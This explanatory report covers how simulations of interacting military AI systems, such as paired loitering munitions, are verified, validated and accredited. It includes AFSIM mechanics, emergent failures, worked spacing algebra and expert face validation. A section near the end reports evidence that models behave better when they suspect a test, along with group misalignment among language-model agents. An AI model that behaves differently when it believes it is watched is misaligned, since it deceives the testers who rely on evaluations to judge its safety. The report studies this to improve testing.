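# Verification, validation and accreditation of simulations of interacting military AI systems

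## Simulating groups of military AI systems: the basic ideas

Verification, validation and accreditation are the steps by which an armed force decides whether to rely on a computer simulation for a particular purpose. Engineers check the program against its design, analysts compare its results with the real world, and an official then approves or rejects the simulation for that purpose. These steps are harder for groups of AI-enabled weapons from different makers, because the behaviour that matters may appear only when particular systems operate together, and there are many possible combinations. Ten types of drone form 45 different pairs and 120 different trios, even without varying the weather, terrain or jamming. Testers will fly only a few of these combinations on a range, so most of the testing has to be done in simulation.

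Josh Wallin's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), opens with a fictional case set in 2035. A surveillance drone flying at 5,000 metres over eastern Europe spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A nearby commander sends two loitering munitions, small armed drones that can circle over an area before diving on a target. They come from different manufacturers because the commander had nothing else to send. One munition classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming cuts both off from any operator, their batteries are running down, and the vehicle is getting ready to move.

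Wallin considers several ways to resolve the disagreement. The munitions could defer to the surveillance drone, which probably has better sensors. They could call off the strike if there was any doubt, or each could follow its own maker's logic. He does not pick one, and he points out that a working link between the munitions might not be enough, since they could exchange classifications and still disagree. Two human pilots in this position could fall back on training and intuition, but CNAS (2025) noted when it released the report that autonomous systems need their coordination programmed in advance.

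Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a group of interacting systems that none of them shows alone. Wallin does not use the term, and not every fault in his scenario is emergent. At least one munition has misclassified the vehicle, which is an ordinary fault of a single system that a tester could find with one munition and a row of parked vehicles. The pair's response to the disagreement, however, could be emergent. The scenario does not specify the software, but suppose both makers wrote the same sensible rule, to circle and look again if a partner reports a different classification. Two munitions, each confident in its classification, can then circle until their batteries run out while the tank drives off. A munition flying alone would never do this, because it has no partner to trigger the rule.

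Emergent behaviour can also help. In a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen argued that a drone swarm can become more reliable as a whole while its individual drones become less predictable, because defenders find such a swarm harder to stop. He gave no measurements. If he is right, an analyst who adjusts a simulation to remove every surprising result will also remove some useful ones.

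### How an agent-based combat simulation runs

An agent-based simulation contains separate entities that each decide and act by their own rules or software. Group outcomes, such as a stalemate between munitions, follow from the entities' interactions and are not written into the program. One example is the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), which the US government owns. Its main users work in defence acquisition, operations analysis and research, according to DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre. *Unified Behavior Framework for Discrete Event Simulation Systems* (Kamrud, 2015), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes AFSIM's workings in detail. An Air Force Research Laboratory handout, *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), lists the same basic parts.

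The analyst starts by building entities, which AFSIM calls platforms. A platform does very little until the analyst attaches components to it: sensors, weapons, communications equipment, a mover that governs how it travels, and processors that turn incoming information into behaviour. For a loitering munition, the mover would hold speed, turning circle and battery life, and the sensor would hold the camera's range and error rates. The analyst writes all this in text files and places the platforms in a simulated landscape.

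Each platform then acts on information from its own sensors and messages, which may be wrong. Kamrud describes a perception processor that keeps a separate picture of threats, friendly assets and peers for every agent. The analyst can limit how many threats an agent tracks and how often it refreshes them. An "expert" pilot, for example, tracks 16 threats and refreshes them every five seconds. AFRL presents this perception-based design as a way to represent the fog of war. The example of the two munitions requires it, because they could never disagree about the vehicle's identity if the program gave the true identity to every entity.

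The agent then decides what to do. In the AFSIM of 2015, agents typically did this with a behaviour tree, a method that largely grew out of the video game *Halo 2*. At regular intervals, a signal passes from the root of the tree through branches to the leaves, each of which holds one behaviour, such as "pursue target" or "return to base". A leaf checks whether its conditions hold, acts if they do, and returns success, running or failure. A "selector" branch tries its leaves from left to right and stops at the first that does not fail. A "sequence" branch goes on to the next leaf only when the last one has succeeded. A munition's tree might be a selector over "look again if partner disagrees", "attack if confident" and "keep circling". If the first two leaves were swapped, a munition that was confident but whose partner disagreed would attack instead of looking again.

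The agent acts by commanding its own platform's parts to turn, transmit or fire. The command changes the simulated world, and other platforms sense the change and decide again. All the interaction in the simulation comes from this loop.

Small differences in timing can change what happens in a simulation. AFSIM is a discrete-event simulator, which means it keeps a list of coming events with their times, works out the consequences of the earliest, adds any new events these cause, and jumps to the next. A message that arrives one second before a munition's next decision can make it circle, but if the message arrives one second later, the munition has already dived.

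The program draws random numbers to determine whether a camera detects the vehicle, how the software classifies it and whether the warhead hits, so one run gives one possible course of events. Analysts repeat the run many times with the same inputs and new random numbers, then study the spread of results. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends this practice, known as Monte Carlo analysis.

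Suppose each munition classifies the vehicle correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An estimate of that probability from *n* runs has a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82 / *n*), or about 12 percentage points with ten runs and 1.2 with a thousand. Suppose instead that both makers trained their classifiers on the same photographs, so that the two err on the same vehicles. In the extreme case they never disagree, and the probability that both are wrong rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. More runs of the first model would not reveal this, because it assumes the errors are independent. The Department of Defense guidebook separates statistical uncertainty, which analysts can reduce with more samples, from knowledge uncertainty, which they can reduce only with data collected under new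 conditions. For mixed groups of AI systems, knowledge uncertainty is probably the larger of the two.

Kamrud's own scenario shows how much the decision step can change a group outcome. Four attacking drones and two jamming aircraft go after six high-value targets defended by surface-to-air missile sites and four fighter jets flown by simulated agents. Kamrud gave the agents one set of behaviours and combined them in two ways. In the competitive design, the behaviour with the highest vote took sole control; in the cooperative design, the program merged the highest-voted parts of several behaviours into one action. Both designs shot down every attacker, but the cooperative fighters reacted in 55.2 seconds and the defenders lost three of the six targets, compared with 65.2 seconds and five targets in the competitive design. Kamrud attributed the difference to the firing behaviour, which kept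 interrupting the pursuit it needed for an accurate track. He reports only one outcome for each design, so readers cannot tell how much the results would vary with different random numbers. Four fighters from one designer also differ greatly from many AI systems built by rival firms.

### Imitated rules and the system's own software

Kamrud's fighters follow rules that he wrote to stand in for a pilot's decisions. An analyst can simulate an AI system the same way, by reading the maker's description, writing a behaviour tree and some error rates to match, and running thousands of engagements with little computation. But such an agent contains only what the analyst thought to put in. If the analyst never imagined two munitions disagreeing, the simulated pair will either not respond to a disagreement or respond in a way that the real pair would not. In *Extending AFSIM with Behavioral Emergence*,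 Choate made a related complaint about the techniques that AFSIM then offered, which required a designer to write methods for every combination of circumstances an agent might meet. Choate and Kamrud use "emergence" in a narrower sense, for a complex pattern that arises when simple behaviours combine inside one agent. Kamrud's example is a fighter that averages "evade" and "pursue" and flies a heading in between.

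The alternative is to run the maker's actual software inside the simulation. The simulation feeds the software synthetic camera images and messages in the format the real munition would receive, and passes the software's commands to a simulated airframe and warhead. Engineers call this software-in-the-loop simulation, or hardware-in-the-loop simulation if they also connect real equipment such as the onboard computer. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for the Pentagon's testers, covers both.

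AFSIM could support such a link, since DSIAC notes that developers can write their own plug-ins or adaptors in C++, but getting one to work may be difficult. Manufacturers may not want to hand over their code. A neural network that needs real time to process each image will slow down a simulation that otherwise jumps from event to event, and a classifier trained on photographs may respond oddly to computer-drawn trees. Running the real software means the analyst no longer has to guess how the munition makes decisions, but still has to guess what it senses.

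### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking only that the simulation's code correctly implements its design. Suppose the design requires each of the two munitions to look again once when its partner disagrees and then to abort. A tester can stage a disagreement and watch whether the simulated munition follows those steps.

Kamrud's thesis contains the kind of error that verification is meant to catch. He writes that a sequence branch continues as long as its leaves succeed, but in the listing beside that text, the branch returns failure as soon as a leaf succeeds. This is surely a misprint rather than a fault in AFSIM, but a programmer who copied the listing would build a munition that stops after its first successful step. Where the makers' own software runs inside the simulation, testers also have to check the connections. For example, one maker's software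 might report confidence from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0 to 100. An adaptor that passed the numbers across unchanged would break any rule that compared them.

Validation means determining how closely the simulation matches the real world for a stated use. Simulated pairs should disagree about as often as real pairs would over the same vehicles, and should then behave as real pairs would. A simulation with flawless code can still fail validation because its design may be wrong. The US Department of Defense's standing instruction, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), defines validation as a matter of degree. A useful result is therefore a measured gap between the simulation and the real world, with its uncertainty, since a commander learns very little from the word "valid" alone.

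Accreditation is an authority's official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a stated use. For US operational tests, the authority is an operational test agency. The authority weighs the evidence and may decide, for example, that planners can use the simulation to choose a rule for resolving disagreements between two munitions. The decision depends partly on risk. A gap between simulated and real behaviour that would be harmless in a classroom demonstration may be intolerable when the simulation's output determines whether a weapon fires near friendly troops.

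### Intended use, referent and fidelity

Validation and accreditation depend on the simulation's intended use, which is the specific question or decision for which people validate and accredit it. The Department of Defense instruction requires users to state the intended use, which it defines to include the class of problem, how they will apply the simulation and the kind of output they want.

In Kamrud's scenario, for example, the two jamming aircraft did not jam, because the version of AFSIM that his institute had received lacked some of the necessary code. He left them in as targets. This did little harm to his comparison of ways to build the fighters' decision-making, but the results would be almost useless for predicting whether such a raid would succeed.

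The same is true of the munitions. A planner who asks whether battery life allows a second look needs an accurate flight model but very little detail in the classifier model. A planner who asks how likely a strike on friendly troops is needs to know what errors the classifiers make on friendly vehicles under trees, and whether the two makers' classifiers err on the same vehicles. Even verification depends on the use, because the use determines what the design should include. A program that leaves out messages between munitions could match its specification perfectly and still not help someone study how the munitions coordinate.

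To validate a simulation, an analyst needs a referent, meaning data or knowledge about the real world to compare it with, such as flight logs or established aerodynamics. A referent for each munition alone is fairly easy to get, since its maker will have tested it. A referent for the pair requires that someone has flown the pair, or something much like it, and for most combinations probably nobody has. Referents for the two single systems are not enough to validate a simulation of the group. The Department of Defense manual warns that separately accredited models can give wrong group-level outputs when combined.

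Fidelity is how closely and in how much detail a simulation represents the real system and its surroundings. It is easy to mistake for validity, but a simulation might draw every leaf on the trees around the tank and still have the wrong rule for disagreement. A much cruder program with the right rule would be more useful to the planner. Kamrud deliberately kept his attacking drones simple, having them fly fixed routes and bomb assigned targets, which made the defenders' performance easier to compare.

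### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Defence analysts also sort simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people use real systems. For example, crews might launch two munitions over a range at a real vehicle, with no real enemy involved. In a virtual simulation, real people use simulated systems, as when an operator at a console tries to contact munitions that exist only in the computer. In a constructive simulation, such as an ordinary AFSIM run, both the people and the systems are simulated. Exercises can mix these categories, for example by having a real munition exchange messages with a simulated one.

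These categories suit crewed weapons best. When a manufacturer's software steers a simulated airframe without an operator, there are no people to classify, but the decision-making software is real. For autonomous systems, stating which of the software, airframe, sensors and surroundings are real is more informative.

### What each kind of evidence compares

The Department of Defense manual allows testers to use live data from manufacturers' trials, official tests, training and combat. Statistical methods can then show whether simulated and live results differ by more than chance would explain. People who know the system still have to judge whether the difference matters to a mission, and their judgement is often all that is available for conditions that nobody can test live. The evidence for a simulation of interacting AI systems comes in six kinds, each of which compares the simulation with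 something different.

| Kind of evidence | What it compares the simulation with | Example for the two munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical or logical results about interacting systems | Work out whether two "look again" rules can circle forever |
| Expert judgement | The expectations of people who know the real systems | Ask drone operators to watch a replay of the disagreement |
| Experiments inside the simulation | Its own design, and its own results under other inputs | Vary message delay and see when the pair stops agreeing |
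| Historical data | Records of past tests, exercises and combat | Use old flight logs of each munition |
| Live joint tests | The real systems operating together | Fly both munitions at one ambiguous vehicle |
| Models of different fidelity | Another simulation, with more or less detail | Check imitated rules against runs of the makers' software |

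## Theory: why accurate models of single systems can give a wrong model of the group

A simulation can match the manufacturers' data on each single system and still predict the group's behavior incorrectly. This can happen with just two vehicles that are meant to keep a fixed distance apart.

### Two vehicles keeping their distance

Suppose two uncrewed vehicles travel in line with a target gap of 20 metres. At every step, a vehicle measures the error in the gap (the actual gap minus 20 metres) and moves to correct *k* times that error. With *k* = 0.5, it removes half the error. With *k* = 1.2, it overcorrects, so a gap 10 metres too long becomes 2 metres too short.

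If the partner holds a steady course and does not react, an error of *e* becomes

*e* − *ke* = (1 − *k*)*e*.

If both vehicles react to the same error, each takes away *ke*, and the error becomes

*e* − 2*ke* = (1 − 2*k*)*e*.

The error shrinks to zero only when the multiplier in brackets is between −1 and 1. This requires *k* to be between 0 and 2 if the partner is passive, and between 0 and 1 if both vehicles react. A vehicle with *k* between 1 and 2 will therefore settle in any test against a passive partner but never against a copy of itself.

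Suppose the real vehicles have a *k* of 1.2, but the analyst who built the simulation set it to 0.9. If the gap starts 10 metres too long, the errors in metres are as follows.

| Step | Real vehicle, passive partner | Simulated vehicle, passive partner | Real pair, both reacting | Simulated pair, both reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | −0.2 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
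| 1 | −2 | 1 | −14 | −8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −27.4 | −5.1 |

With a passive partner, the real and simulated vehicles both come within half a metre of the right gap in two steps, so the simulation would pass a test limited to that case. When two of the vehicles are paired, the gap in the simulation swings but settles, while the real gap swings wider each time. The real gap goes from 30 metres to 6, then to 39.6, and the vehicles collide on the third step.

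A tester who could measure the gap to within half a metre could have caught the mistake from the single-vehicle data. After one step the real vehicle is 2 metres too close and the simulated one is still 1 metre too far away, so the tester would notice the difference and work out that *k* is 1.2. This 3-metre discrepancy hardly matters for one vehicle, but it is enough to reverse the result for two.

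Vehicles from different makers will have different values of *k*. The multiplier is then 1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂, and the pair settles only if the two values add up to less than 2. The real vehicle, with a *k* of 1.2, settles slowly with a partner at 0.7 but does not settle with one at 0.9. Neither maker can tell whether its vehicle is safe in a pair without knowing the other vehicle's *k*. Systems that settle in pairs may also fail to settle in threes. If three systems each corrected a fraction *k* of one shared error, such as excess noise on a common radio channel, the multiplier would be 1 − 3*k*. A *k* of 0.9, which would settle in a pair, would then make the error grow.

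Something similar happens with ordinary cars. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) fitted a model to data from a luxury electric saloon using commercial cruise control to follow another car. It found the system "string unstable", meaning that some disturbances grow as they pass back from car to car. After a realistic slow-down, however, a platoon of moderate size damped the disturbance and only a longer one amplified it, so a test with a few cars could easily have missed the problem. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) simulated disturbances passing down a platoon to the last car, where the cruise control disengages. Cruise control reacts only to the car in front, so the mechanism differs from that of two vehicles correcting for each other, and it involves no learned behaviour. The example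 still shows that data from one car following another can support a conclusion about a group, if the analyst knows the right equation and thinks to ask about groups.

### Why testers use passive partners anyway

Researchers who test self-driving cars often replay recorded traffic around the car. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used reacting traffic for training but recorded traffic for testing, because reacting traffic would have mixed the car's errors with errors in the model of the other road users. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, also uses recorded traffic. The paper lists the traffic's inability to react as a limitation, but notes that reacting models can be unstable or unrealistic.

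Scoring a car on how closely it matches recorded journeys measures the wrong thing for a group, although it is a sensible way to measure one car. Even for one car, the scores can mislead. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reviews earlier work by Dauner and colleagues, who found that these scores do not predict how well a car drives once its actions affect what happens next. They attributed this to small errors that build up, unfamiliar situations and surrounding cars that do not react.

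Replacing the recording with simulated drivers helps only if those drivers react correctly. According to *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), popular benchmarks for traffic simulators mainly score how realistic the traffic looks. ReactSim-Bench instead makes the test car deliberately depart from the recording and tests how the simulated traffic responds. Testers of military systems could similarly have one real munition behave unusually and compare its real partner's response with the simulated partner's.

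### When models of the parts are enough

In the spacing example, the combined model fails only because *k* is wrong. With the right *k*, adding the two vehicles' reactions gives the right answer for the pair. Waites (2021) described a general case of this kind in a mailing-list post titled *Credibility “for EACH USE”*. Another list member had recalled a proof by Mikel Petty, a simulation researcher, that the validity of two models implies nothing about the validity of their combination. Waites had not seen the proof but thought it very likely true in general. He offered an exception for systems whose overall rate of change is the sum of two known effects. An analyst can then alternate between the two models over short time steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter.

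The behavior of a group of AI systems may not be the sum of its members' behavior. Testing a munition alone never triggers its rule to look again when a partner disagrees, so even a perfect record of each munition's accuracy, speed and battery life would give modelers no data for simulating that rule.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that AI agents can be safe alone but unsafe together. It defines a system of agents as unsafe if any of them ever requests a program from a dangerous set, and constructs two families of numbered agents, α and β. Every agent is safe alone, whatever its input, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match, so α₃ is unsafe with β₃ but safe with β₄. If each family had 100 members, 100 of the 10,000 mixed pairs would be unsafe, and a tester who tried one mixed pair at random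 would have a 1 per cent chance of finding an unsafe one. The proof does not show how common such pairs are among real products.

Experiments with language models suggest that group failures occur in practice as well as in theory. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams in a simulated consultancy and software firm. The teams met their business goals better than the single agents but followed the ethical standards set for the models less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of the job overlooked constraints on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents whose individual positions were acceptable drifted into stable, unacceptable group positions because they copied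 the majority.

The arrangement of a group can matter as much as its members. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that putting the same agents in a different order changed approval rates by up to 59 percentage points. That figure comes from a small model, Llama 3B, though the paper reports consistent effects at other sizes.

These agents exchanged text in office-like tasks, and none of them steered a weapon. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that the studies define good behaviour differently and that none establishes that the individual agents were faultless before they interacted. Some of the group failures may therefore have started as individual ones. The advice in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds either way. The paper recommends assembling all the agents as their users will deploy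 them and running them over many rounds, because group failures often take time to build up.

### Weak and strong emergence

Writers on simulation often divide emergent behaviour into weak and strong. *Detecting Intelligent Agent Behavior with Environment Abstraction in Complex Air Combat Systems* (Mittal, Doyle and Watz, 2013) calls it weak if it reduces to the behaviour of the parts and strong if it does not. *Simulation-based Complex Adaptive Systems* (Mittal and Risco-Martín) adopts a classification more useful to testers, based on what a simulation can reproduce. A simplified model predicts "simple" emergence. Weak emergence appears consistently in a simulation, although a simpler calculation would not predict it. Strong emergence appears only in some runs, and nobody can explain why. "Spooky" emergence contradicts the system's known properties, and even a simulation as complex as the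 real system cannot reproduce it.

The diverging pair is simple emergence to anyone who knows that *k* is 1.2, since one line of algebra predicts it. It would look like spooky emergence to an analyst who believes that *k* is 0.9, because it contradicts what the analyst believes about the vehicles and no number of simulation runs will produce it. The label therefore depends partly on how good the analyst's model is. Testers can look for weak emergence by running the simulation, and for strong emergence by running it many times. If the simulation lacks the cause of a behaviour, they will find the behaviour only by running the real systems.

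Simulations can also produce emergent behaviour that the real systems lack. Mittal and Risco-Martín warn that joining several simulators can create such behaviour if events arrive out of order, and they see no way to check for this when the simulators are proprietary and closed-source. An air force that linked two manufacturers' simulators could waste months studying a "swarm behaviour" caused by a fault in the link.

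### Different rules, same group pattern

Records of the whole group are valuable for checking the simulation, but several different models may fit them equally well.

Suppose an analyst has a record of two vehicles from different makers in which the spacing error went 10, −8, 6.4. The multiplier is −0.8, so the two values of *k* must add up to 1.8. The first maker's vehicle could have a *k* of 0.9, 1.2 or 1.8, with the second at 0.9, 0.6 or 0, where 0 means it does not react at all. The analyst cannot tell from the record which pair is correct. A planner might next ask whether two vehicles from the first maker would work together, and the answer depends on that maker's *k*. The spacing error would settle at 0.9, diverge at 1.2, and diverge much faster at 1.8.

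Biologists have met this problem in studies of flocks and shoals. An early model by Reynolds used only three rules, and many later models used slightly different ones. *A note on the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions* (2014) observes that almost all of them produce realistic-looking groups for some range of settings. There is also more than one explanation for how marching locusts switch direction together, which depends on how crowded they are. *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency* (2017) reproduced the switching with a model of what each locust perceives and how it decides, and showed that under suitable conditions this model reduces to simpler ones proposed earlier.

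In the social sciences, *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems* (2013) discusses how to choose between models that all generate data matching the real world. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) explains that when an agent-based model produces a pattern, this shows that its rules are sufficient to cause the pattern, but other rules might cause it too. A simulated drone swarm that looks lifelike to an audience is therefore little evidence that the drones follow the right rules.

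Better records can narrow the choice. In the spacing example, analysts could tell how much each vehicle contributed from a log of each vehicle's own movements, but not from a log of the gap alone. *Determining interaction rules in animal swarms* (2009) introduced a method for working out individuals' rules from their tracks and used it to recover the rules behind a simulated swarm. The swarm was simulated because no suitable public data on large real swarms existed. Analysts can also build several candidate models and look for a situation in which they disagree. For the two vehicles, swapping one partner would be enough. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends this practice, along with testing how sensitive the results are to each setting.

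### Too many situations to sample

Unlike the spacing rule, which has one input and no memory, an AI-enabled weapon has a great many inputs, remembers some of what it has seen and may be on any of several missions. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) call the result a state-space explosion in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses. They judge the state space, the set of all combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions, to be too large for anyone to test even a representative sample.

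If 20 yes-or-no conditions affected a system's decision, there would be about a million combinations, and a simulator doing a thousand runs a second could run them all in under 18 minutes. Two interacting systems with 20 conditions each would have about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take the same simulator almost 35 years. Adding agents also lengthens each run. *Pandora's Toolbox* shows that, under certain limits on the agents, a dangerous request must come within a fixed number of steps if it comes at all, but each added agent multiplies the total by the number of steps for one agent. If that number were 1,000 for one agent, it would be a billion for three.

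Testers can learn about a very large set of combinations from a sample if they know roughly how to draw it, just as pollsters can learn about millions of people by interviewing a thousand. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers of autonomous systems usually can't do this because they don't know how often the system will meet each combination in use, even when no enemy is involved. An enemy adds to the problem by looking for the combinations that cause trouble. In a group, each system also senses the others' behaviour, so an update to one maker's software can change the situations that every other system meets.

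Suppose a simulated pair of munitions fails in 1 of every 1,000 situations that an analyst draws at random. That rate depends on how the analyst draws the situations. If the failures all occur when two vehicles stand close together under trees, and the enemy usually parks that way, the failure rate in combat could be far higher.

Sparrow and colleagues exempt from this problem systems that compare a few sensor readings with thresholds, such as anti-lock brakes. For other systems, they want instruments that record what the machine perceived, how it reasoned and which action it selected, because a failed mission does not show which of these went wrong. They also want efficient ways to search for trouble spots, which is a task for experiments inside the simulation. Systems have grown since their 2018 paper. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes neural networks with as many as trillions of learned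 parameters, whose behaviour engineers cannot predict by reading the code.

### Predicting behaviour outside the tests

Engineers have long made reliable predictions from a few tests. Werner (2023), then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, explains why in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. He argues that well-established physical laws, combined with a limited number of live tests, can support credible predictions for untested conditions.

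Werner's main example is a 14-by-22-foot wind tunnel at NASA's Langley centre. Engineers test a small model of an aircraft there and use a computer model of airflow to scale the results up to full size. The tunnel data calibrate and check the computer model, which helps engineers decide what to test next. Once the full-sized aircraft is built, its measured performance provides another check. Werner also cites the US nuclear weapons programme, which has relied on simulation since underground nuclear tests ended in the 1990s. Its scientists start from known physics and check their models against new experiments and records of past tests.

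A physical law lets engineers predict how a system will behave in conditions they haven't tested. Air drag, for example, rises roughly with the square of speed. If a drone meets 5 newtons of drag at 20 metres per second and 20 newtons at 40, an engineer can predict about 45 newtons at 60 without flying it that fast. But if the drone's classifier is right 95 per cent of the time when leaves hide a tenth of a vehicle, and 90 per cent when they hide a third, no law gives its accuracy when leaves hide half the vehicle, or when a camouflage net hides a third. An analyst can draw a smooth curve through the two known points, but the classifier's accuracy may not follow it.

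Werner does not discuss learned behaviour. His argument still holds for much of a military simulation, because flight paths, battery life and radio range obey physical laws, but it does not extend to what the software decides to do. CNAS describes a well-known 2022 experiment in which an agent was trained to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. No number of tests on the original courses could have shown whether the agent had learned "get the coin" or "go right". Much larger models have since shown a similar weakness. CNAS reports that in 2025 Anthropic, an AI developer, found that standard safety training could leave models behaving well on prompts like those in the training but badly on other tasks.

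Learned systems show some law-like regularities. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which prediction error and driving failures followed a power law as the researchers added data and computing power. With such a curve, a developer could estimate the failure rate of a larger model before building it. But the power law held within one family of network designs and not across different designs, so a force that mixes systems from several makers probably cannot rely on such a curve.

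Test results may also fail to carry over to the field because some AI agents behave differently when they recognise a test. CNAS reports evidence that models are more likely to avoid misconduct if they believe someone is evaluating them. Its figures come from Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some evaluations, the model showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, misconduct increased. The model is now a year old, and CNAS notes that there has been little research on how military settings affect such behaviour.

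A language-model agent that plans missions or assigns targets to other systems might detect that it is in a simulation, for example because the messages are too tidy or the terrain too repetitive, and behave well for that reason. A munition's image classifier is unlikely to do this. Records from a test range would have the same flaw, because the agent could also recognize the range as a test. The simulation could therefore match its referent closely while both misrepresent how the agent behaves in combat.

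### Validating for a bounded use

Defenders of simulation can answer much of this by pointing out that nobody needs a model that is right about every group in every situation. Mittal and Risco-Martín describe validation in terms of how useful a model is in a particular scenario, and the Pentagon's rules tie it to a stated intended use. If a decision concerns only a small part of the state space, an analyst can ignore the rest.

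The spacing example supports this reply up to a point. If the intended use is to predict how one vehicle follows a truck that ignores it, the simulation is good enough, because its error falls from 3 metres after one step to 30 centimetres after two. The same simulation and data are not enough to predict how two of the vehicles behave together. The mistake was to apply evidence gathered for one use to another.

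Stating the use correctly also shows how accurate the data must be. For the pair, the data must show whether *k* is above or below 1. A tester who starts a vehicle 10 metres too far from a passive partner and measures the next error as −2 metres, give or take 1 metre, knows that *k* lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and that the pair will diverge. If the measurement is accurate only to within 3 metres, *k* could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5, and the tester cannot tell whether the pair will diverge. Analysts therefore have to work back from the group outcome to the precision they need for each system. They can do this with algebra for two vehicles, but nobody has the formula for two munitions run by neural networks.

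The limits of a model's validated use are also easy to forget. According to a National Academies study of defence modelling, developers have strong reasons not to be clear about their models' shortcomings. They may advertise that their models combine freely when they have only made certain models work together within a narrow domain, and managers may then see no need to pay for anything better.

Even a correctly stated limit on a simulation's use can fail to prevent accidents in the field. Suppose the army corrects its vehicles so that *k* is 0.9, and the simulation and the real pair now agree. Then jamming delays the measurements, so that each vehicle reacts to the error from one step earlier. With that delay, a pair settles only if *k* is below 0.5. An error that has been 10 metres for two steps becomes −8 metres and then −26, and with a 20-metre gap the vehicles collide. Neither vehicle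 has changed, and the simulation is still accurate for the use the army validated. To stay within that use, the crews would need to know that the validation covered only measurements without delay, and be able to tell when the measurements were delayed.

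## Expert judgement of simulated behaviour

When analysts have no formula for a group's behaviour and no record of the real group operating, they can still use face validation, which means asking people who know the real systems whether the simulated behaviour looks right. The Dupuy Institute's *face validation* (2019), a blog post from a US organisation that studies historical combat, traces the term to a US Army pamphlet, which describes experts comparing a simulation's structure and output with their own estimate of the real world. The experts' knowledge is therefore the referent. Pilots have this knowledge of fighter tactics, but hardly anyone yet has experience of mixed groups of AI-enabled weapons.

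### How a panel judges a simulation

In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) set out a full procedure and tried it on computer-controlled enemy fighters for training Dutch F-16 pilots. Professionals had already written four sets of behaviour, each for a team of four aircraft. Toubman generated four more by machine learning and had experts rate both kinds.

The organiser first chooses the reviewers. Toubman divided the work among three groups: four former instructor pilots helped write the rating form, 17 pilots flew against the simulated enemies, and five weapons instructors from another air base rated recordings of the fights. A panel for a mixed group of drones would probably also need engineers from each maker, because an operator may know what a munition usually does without knowing why.

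The organiser decides what to tell the pilots and raters. In Toubman's study, neither group knew which enemies had been created with machine learning, so they could not mark those down for that reason alone. Toubman told the raters how experienced the pilots were, because two instructors in a trial run could not judge an enemy's intelligence without knowing how good its opponents were.

The raters watched the pilots' cockpit displays and listened to their radio calls. Toubman had hoped each would rate all 33 recordings in three hours, but a trial run showed this was too many, so each rated ten. They scored nine statements, such as "Red air forced blue air to change their tactical plan", on five-point scales, mostly from "never" to "always". Toubman and the instructors had tried to tie the scores to specific observable events but could not find suitable ones. Some raters found it hard to work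 without measurable quantities, and several said they had no way to judge whether the aircraft moved realistically.

Toubman used an equivalence test to compare the two sets of ratings. An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are the same and looks for evidence of a difference, so it can miss a large difference when the sample is small and noisy. An equivalence test assumes that the averages differ by more than a set margin and looks for evidence that they do not. The ratings were equivalent on six of the nine statements. The machine-generated teams scored higher on two others, which concerned how often they came within threatening range (3.92 against 3.18) and how often they reacted to the reach of the pilots' missiles (3.33 against 2.75). The result for the remaining statement was inconclusive. Toubman concluded that the generated behaviour was valid for training "to a moderate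 extent".

That conclusion depends on a generous margin, between 0.59 and 1.00 points on a five-point scale. Toubman's formula widens the margin when ratings are few or scattered, so a larger difference is acceptable with a smaller panel. The baseline was also a simulation. The raters gave the professionals' teams an average of 2.86 for intelligent behaviour, slightly below "sometimes", and a generated team could match that score without fighting like a real enemy.

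Raters will disagree, and the organiser has to decide how to respond. Toubman measured raters' consistency at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.77. Researchers usually call this moderate. Averaging the scores can hide a split. If three raters give a manoeuvre 5 and two give it 1, the average is 3.4, a mild approval that none of them expressed. Replaying the manoeuvre and asking both groups of raters what they saw is more useful, especially if one group knows something about the software.

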